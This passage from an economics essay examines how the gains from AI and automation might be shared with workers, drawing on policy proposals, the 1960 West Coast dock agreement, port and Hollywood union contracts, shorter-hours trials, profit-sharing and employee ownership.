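Developers have good reason to build tools that replace workers if their customers want them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect competition to bring other kinds of tools to market eventually if those would also make money, but they think it could take a long time. The leading AI companies have organised themselves around selling automation to large firms, and start-ups that build on those companies' systems, or sell to those companies, tend to follow. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

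They also blame the ambition, common among AI researchers, to build machines that outperform people at everything. Suppose a tool that helps nurses diagnose patients costs $1 million to develop and earns $300,000 a year. Over 10 years it is an excellent investment. A developer who thinks a machine will do nurses' whole job in three years would expect to earn only $900,000 and wouldn't build the tool.

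Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson doubted in February 2026 that such machines were close. AI has improved quickly since then, so a developer who bets on full automation may be making a reasonable forecast. This explanation has the least data behind it. The three economists describe their view of the market as informal and say that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes into each kind of tool.

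Their main remedy is for governments to ask for different tools, starting in the sectors they already fund. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of it. Public money also covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. Agencies could set goals for tools that support nurses and teachers, and the public insurers could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. The American government has used public money this way before. In 2009 only about 10 per cent of American hospitals had electronic health records, and a law passed that year paid hospitals that adopted them and penalised those that didn't. Within a decade nearly all hospitals had them.

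That law shows that a government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can choose one staff will like. Many doctors complain that electronic records take time away from patients. Public bodies also want to save money, as Britain's tax authority did when it employed fewer advisers and left callers on hold.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also propose research grants, prize competitions and a central team of government AI experts. Stricter antitrust enforcement would block some mergers and stop big AI companies from pricing rivals out of the market, leaving more room for start-ups with other ideas. But new developers would sell to the same customers, and if those customers want to cut staff, more competition may only give them cheaper tools to do it.

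### Objections to steering technology

Gans thinks these policies have no clear connection to any cause. He calls them a "laundry list" of things Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would like anyway, and wants them to say first what the market fails to price. Some of the policies would also hurt workers whom the three economists describe as experts. For example, loosening licensing rules would let nurse practitioners with AI do more of what doctors do, and Gans remarks that doctors wouldn't consider this pro-worker.

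His demand is a useful test of each cause. The tax gap meets it, because tax makes hiring someone cost more than that person's time is worth. Replacing workers who earn rents also meets it, because the owner doesn't bear their loss. Poor measurement of quality does not, because a firm that overlooks a profitable expansion bears the loss itself and can lose customers to a better-run rival. Wrongly betting on full automation also fails the test, because the developer loses its own money. These last two problems call for better management more than for new laws, unless the mistakes also leave many people out of work.

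*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that governments can't foresee which tools will help workers. Its examples are spreadsheets, which created new careers in financial analysis, and cash machines. Teller jobs later fell, which weakens the second example but also shows how hard prediction is.

The objection applies most strongly to policies that require officials to choose particular tools. In the repair shop, doing better repairs (use C) pays the owner $200 a day less than cutting jobs (use A) but creates $750 more in total. A subsidy of slightly over $200 a day would lead the owner to choose better repairs. The calculation assumes that a better repair is worth $15 more to a customer. If it were worth less than $7.50 more, better repairs would create less in total than cutting jobs, and the subsidy would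 make things worse. An official would have to know how much more the better work is worth to customers for every shop and every tool.

Changing tax rates requires no such knowledge. Acemoglu told Brookings in 2020 that removing distortions from the tax system has the advantage of leaving decisions about automation to private firms.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also concede that worker-friendly tools may not be technically feasible yet, or may earn less than the alternatives. They doubt that this is the full explanation, but if it is, firms that cut jobs are not making a mistake, and better information won't change their decisions. AEI would leave the choice to firms and spend public money on training and a stronger safety net, while keeping markets competitive. This would reduce the harm to people who lose their jobs, but it would not make managers less likely to cut jobs.

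## Agreements and ownership that share the gain with workers

Workers can receive part of the gain from automation even when managers have a strong incentive to cut jobs. A union can bargain for a payment, or an employer can offer shorter hours, a share of profit or shares in the company. Some of these arrangements only divide the gain differently, while others also change how much an owner profits from cutting a job, which may change how the firm uses the technology.

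### The 1960 agreement on the West Coast docks

Before shipping containers, gangs of longshoremen loaded and unloaded much of a ship's cargo by hand. On the US West Coast, their union had won rules that limited the pace of work. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds, and employers had to put eight men in each hold, although most jobs needed only two to four at a time. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes four men playing cards while the other four worked.

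The union gave up most of these rules in October 1960, in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) of the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the shipping and cargo-handling companies. The companies could now use any labour-saving machine and didn't have to hire anyone they didn't need. The minimum gang in the hold fell from eight men to four, though loading by hand still required eight. If the two sides disagreed about staffing for a new method, employers could start with their own number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. They still had to follow safety rules and could not impose an onerous workload on any individual.

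In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside. About $3 million a year went to retirement, disability and death benefits. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with $7,920, or leave at 62 and take the money in instalments. The other $2 million a year funded a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, which applied if machines or new methods reduced the work but not if trade fell. The employers could deduct up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement.

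Only men who were already fully registered, known as A men, qualified. They approved the deal by 7,882 votes to 1,695, according to *Technology and Change on the Tacoma Waterfront*, a history of one port's dockworkers. Their average age was 50, and according to the history, the retirement payment decided the vote. The B men, who took the heavy jobs that A men left, had no vote and no guarantee.

### Pay, productivity and jobs after 1960

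The main figures come from Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). The table shows his dollar amounts converted to 1960 prices.

| West Coast docks | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (million tons, with bulk cargo counted at a fifth) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (million) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |
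| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.38 | $7.59 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $4.59 | $1.62 |

In the first six years output per hour rose 40 per cent and hourly labour cost rose 30 per cent, so workers received most of the gain. Hours also rose because cargo grew faster than productivity, partly due to shipments for the Vietnam War. The guarantee was never used, and in 1966 the union shared out the $13 million set aside for it, about $1,200 a man. The union then signed a new agreement that raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee.

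Containers spread soon afterwards, and hours halved between 1969 and 1977. The union had given up the guarantee just before its members needed it, and won one back only after a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972. The settlement, described in *Wage Chronology* (1974), a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18.

By 1977 dockworkers moved more than five times as much cargo per hour as in 1960, while hourly labour cost had risen 84 per cent. Most of the saving therefore went to others. Employers used about 40 per cent of the freed hours to handle extra cargo and stopped paying for the rest. These figures overstate the labour saved, because inland warehouse workers now packed and unpacked many of the containers. Keesling also warns that tons per hour is a crude measure when the mix of cargo changes.

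The number of registered longshoremen fell from 14,016 in 1952 to 7,599 in March 2000, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Update* (2000). San Francisco's total dropped from 5,308 to 1,056, while Los Angeles and Long Beach had 4,200, more than at their 1963 peak. In December 2022 the association counted 16,850 registered workers on the coast, including clerks and foremen, 54 per cent more than when it signed a new technology agreement in 2002.

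Carlsson puts the industry's savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, while Keesling cites an estimate of $120 million after costs. The $29 million fund was therefore perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the gain. These estimates must be comparing the actual bill with the cost of moving the extra cargo by the old methods, since the labour cost per ton had fallen only 7 per cent. They also leave out the dockworkers' pay rises.

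The agreement let employers automate, but the total they paid was fixed. Replacing one more longshoreman did not increase it, so the payment gave them no reason to keep more men. A fee for each job lost would have made the least useful machines unprofitable.

### The East Coast port contract

The separate union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts resisted containers and eventually won a guaranteed income for members who lost work to them. A tax on containers was still funding that income in New York in 2005 (Levinson 2012, *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*).

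The ILA's latest agreement, the *Master Contract* with the employers' alliance USMX, runs from October 2024 to September 2030. It covers about 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The contract prohibits terminals and equipment that run without any human involvement, as well as remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Other new technology has to wait until the two sides agree on staffing. Local talks can last 120 days, and a national committee then has 30 days to settle the remaining issues. After that, an arbitrator makes a binding decision, so the union can delay most new technology but not veto it.

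Employers may use remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard, but they need at least one operator for each crane whenever trucks and ships are both being served. This rule affects how employers use technology in a way the 1960 fund did not. A terminal that must keep the operator saves no wages by buying the crane, so the purchase is profitable only if the terminal can store or move more containers. The rule pushes employers to use automation to do better work rather than to cut costs, but it also blocks some machines that would have saved employers more than workers lost.

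Shipping lines also pay royalties for union members on most containerised cargo that members did not pack. The rate is $3 a ton, or $60 on a 20-ton container, with $2 a ton going towards pay and $1 towards health care. The two sides introduced the royalties in three $1 steps, in 1960, 1971 and 1977, and have not raised those amounts since, so inflation has removed most of their value.

The top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63 over the contract. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved it, after a three-day strike the previous autumn.

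### Hollywood writers and AI

American film and television writers won their first terms on AI after striking for 148 days in 2023. Studios must tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and cannot require writers to use AI. Because an AI draft doesn't count as an earlier writer's work, a writer who turns one into a script gets at least the minimum fee for an original screenplay instead of the lower fee for a rewrite. A studio therefore saves little by generating the first draft itself, though it can still order fewer scripts.

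Writers renewed the contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The new contract lasts until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. It adds a requirement that companies notify the union when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). The union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, but the company doesn't have to agree to pay.

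Writers already share in a show's success through residuals, the fees they receive when a studio reuses their work. From 2027 a streaming show that reaches a fifth of a service's American subscribers will earn them a bonus of 75 per cent of the usual residual, up from 50. The bonus gives writers part of the gain if AI helps make a show more popular, but their residuals don't change if AI only makes it cheaper to produce.

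Most minimum fees rise by about 11 per cent over the four years, compared with 62 per cent over six years for the dockworkers' top rate. The writers concentrated on rescuing their health fund while film and television work was shrinking. A port strike also stops trade at once, whereas studios can keep producing for months from finished scripts.

### Shorter hours at the same pay

West Coast dockworkers had wanted a shorter day on full pay before they settled for the 1960 fund. In the repair shop, sending everyone home at midday gave the workers free time worth $750 a day and cost the owner $200. Few owners would volunteer to do this, but they might split the freed hours with their workers.

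Amanda Poole, the personnel chief at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, described that choice at a Fortune conference in October 2026. *Companies are cashing in on AI productivity gains* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes her asking how much of a 20 per cent productivity gain the company should keep and how much it should "give back" to staff. A 20 per cent gain would let people do 40 hours' work in a little over 33. If the company returned half of the freed time, the week would fall to about 36 hours and 40 minutes. With monthly salaries unchanged, output would still rise 10 per cent and hourly pay would rise 9 per cent. Poole said the company hadn't settled on an answer.

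The other speakers had different priorities. Indeed's chief revenue officer said AI saves the company's employees six hours a week, and the company wants to use that time for creative work and innovation. Dropbox's personnel chief worried that people who leave their thinking to AI will lose mental sharpness, and has introduced memory exercises and puzzles. Burleigh reports no commitment from any of the four companies to higher pay or a shorter week. B&FT's *Who owns the AI productivity dividend?* (2026) notes that employers often have a strong contractual claim to the hours an employee saves.

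The best-known trial of shorter hours took place in Britain in 2022, when 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Afterwards, 56 of them continued with shorter hours. Revenue rose by about 1.4 per cent on average during the trial among the employers that reported it. Across the trial, 57 per cent fewer people left than in the same period a year earlier. But the employers had volunteered, and the trial had no comparison group. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,896 workers at 141 organisations in six countries with 285 workers at 12 others. Burnout fell, and health and job satisfaction improved, but the study did not measure output.

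These trials show that some employers can shorten the week without obvious harm, but not what happens when a whole industry has to. Jennifer Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, studied industries where unions negotiated shorter standard hours from 1985. For each hour off the week, hourly pay rose by 2 to 2.4 per cent, roughly enough to keep monthly pay the same. Employment did not rise and may have fallen, which makes sense if productivity doesn't rise enough to cover the higher hourly cost.

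AI could supply the productivity needed for a shorter week. In 2025 Convictional, a software start-up with about a dozen staff, moved to a four-day week on full pay because AI had sped up its work, but one firm that small is weak evidence of what others could do. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, proposes that Congress reduce the standard week from 40 hours to 36, 32 or fewer if AI brings a boom, though he doubts it will. At 3 per cent productivity growth a year, which he would consider impressive, output per hour would rise 34 per cent in a decade. People working 32 hours could then produce about 7 per cent more than they now do in 40.

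### A share of the profit

Under profit-sharing, workers receive a fixed fraction of profit on top of a basic wage. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *The Share Economy* (1984) that this makes firms hire more, because each extra worker adds only the basic wage to the firm's costs. For example, the repair shop, with its new tool and ordinary demand curve, could replace the $200 wage with $150 plus 24 per cent of profit, divided equally among the staff.

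| Workers | Repairs a day | Pay per worker | Owner's profit after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | $224 | $1,178 |
| 10 | 200 | $205 | $1,748 |
| 11¼ | 225 | $200 | $1,772 |

The owner now does best with 11¼ workers instead of 10, and the average worker earns as much as before. But the owner earned more, $1,800, by paying a plain $200 wage, so would need a reason other than profit to offer the scheme.

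The staff have the opposite interest. Five workers who were sure of keeping their jobs would each earn $24 a day more if the shop dismissed the other five than if it hired. The East Coast royalties have the same problem, because a port divides the money it collects among its eligible workers, so each gets more when there are fewer of them. Profit-sharing therefore protects poorly against job cuts if only the workers likely to stay get a vote. Workers who can't tell whether they would keep their jobs have much less reason to want cuts.

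The best evidence on profit-sharing comes from France, where the law makes larger firms share part of their unusually high profits with workers. Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023), in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms*, studied a 1990 reform that extended this requirement from firms with more than 100 employees to those with more than 50. The reform raised the labour share by 1.8 percentage points and lowered the profit share by 1.4, with the extra money going to low-skilled workers. Investment and productivity didn't change, so the reform moved part of the gain to workers without changing its size. The old threshold did hold back some firms' growth, since an unusually large number stayed just below 100 employees until the reform.

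Some workers already receive a share of the profits from AI, mostly at companies that supply it. In September 2025 SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes memory chips for AI systems, agreed with its union to pay staff 10 per cent of its operating profit and removed the cap on their bonuses. Press reports estimated the payment at around 100 million won each, about $70,000. It is rarer for companies that use AI to share the gains, though Klarna has promised to share its savings from AI with staff. But in the layoff-trap model, even giving workers all the profits did little to stop firms from automating too much.

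### Shares in the employer

Workers who own shares in their company can keep receiving dividends after they lose their jobs. Suppose the repair shop's 10 workers each own 2% of it. When the owner dismisses five of them and profit rises from $500 to $1,300 a day, each worker's dividend rises from $10 to $26. If the dismissed workers can keep their shares, the extra $16 replaces about a third of the $50 a day they lose by moving to jobs that pay $150. American employee ownership plans usually buy back the shares of people who leave, so later gains go to those who stay.

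Companies with employee ownership perform slightly better on average. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples covering about 57,000 firms and found a very small correlation, 0.04, between the two. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet, 2014) found that plans holding less than 5 per cent of a company's shares raised both productivity and pay at firms of moderate size. Larger plans had little effect on average, often because companies had set them up to save cash or block a takeover.

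Full worker ownership changes how a firm handles bad times. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, found that Italian worker cooperatives paid about 14 per cent less than conventional firms, and that their pay varied more but their employment varied less. Members seem to accept lower pay to keep jobs. Colleagues who share the profit also have more reason to believe each other's promises to work hard, whereas the factory worker threatened by a $120 machine could not convincingly promise to work hard for less than $135.

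Workers who own shares in their employer risk losing their jobs and their savings together. In 1994 employees of United Airlines accepted pay cuts in return for 55 per cent of the company. It went bankrupt in 2002, and their shares became nearly worthless.

Owning shares has made many employees of AI companies rich. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. A call-centre agent whose work moves to an OpenAI system gets none of that money, and shares in the call centre may also fall in value. To get part of the gain, such workers would need to own shares in companies well beyond their own employer.

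### Future workers and customers

Dockworkers who opposed the 1960 agreement thought it sold working conditions that weren't theirs to sell. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. The agreement does look like a bargain between employers and older men. Weir (1967), whose *B Men and Automation* is hostile to the union's leaders, complains that B men and newer members moved much of the cargo that paid for the fund but received nothing from it. He also reports that accidents rose 20 per cent in the agreement's first year.

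New starters on the East Coast earn less too. In October 2024 they began on $27 an hour, 60 per cent of the top rate. By October 2029 they will begin on $30, which is 48 per cent. But they reach the top rate after four years if they work at least 800 hours a year.

How much the agreement harmed later workers depends on what would have happened without it. West Coast union leaders feared that employers would bring in machines anyway, without paying workers. If they were right, younger workers lost jobs because of containers, and the agreement's fault was that it didn't compensate them. The 1972 settlement partly corrected this by including B men.

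Customers fared better on the West Coast, where the labour cost of moving a ton fell by two-thirds after inflation, though shipping companies may have kept some of that. East Coast customers lose whatever the banned machines would have saved. If remote control let one person on $63 an hour run two cranes, each moving 25 containers an hour, the direct saving in wages would be $1.26 a container, which would hardly affect the price of the goods inside. Customers would lose much more if the restrictions kept ships in port longer.

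### Whether secure workers cooperate with new tools

A guarantee can also increase the gain that the two sides divide. People who know how a job works can help an employer automate it, or they can hide what they know and work slowly. They have more reason to help if they won't lose their pay.

The West Coast docks give this idea some support. The union dropped rules it had defended for more than 20 years, and output per hour rose 40 per cent before most cargo moved in containers. But the period without coastwide strikes had begun earlier, lasting from 1948 to 1971, and the employers' right to withhold money for stoppages also discouraged strikes.

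Wider evidence suggests that relations between managers and workers matter more for productivity than whether there is a union. *Trade Unions and Productivity* (1983) found that unionised workplaces in American manufacturing and construction were more productive on average than non-union ones. Unionised coal mines were more productive than non-union mines in 1965 but less productive in 1975.

Giving workers formal power doesn't seem to discourage investment. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a 1994 change in German law. Companies founded before the change had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while those founded afterwards did not. The companies with worker representatives had more machinery and other capital per worker, and they outsourced less. They did not pay higher wages for similar work, so a say in decisions alone didn't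 get workers a larger share of the gain.
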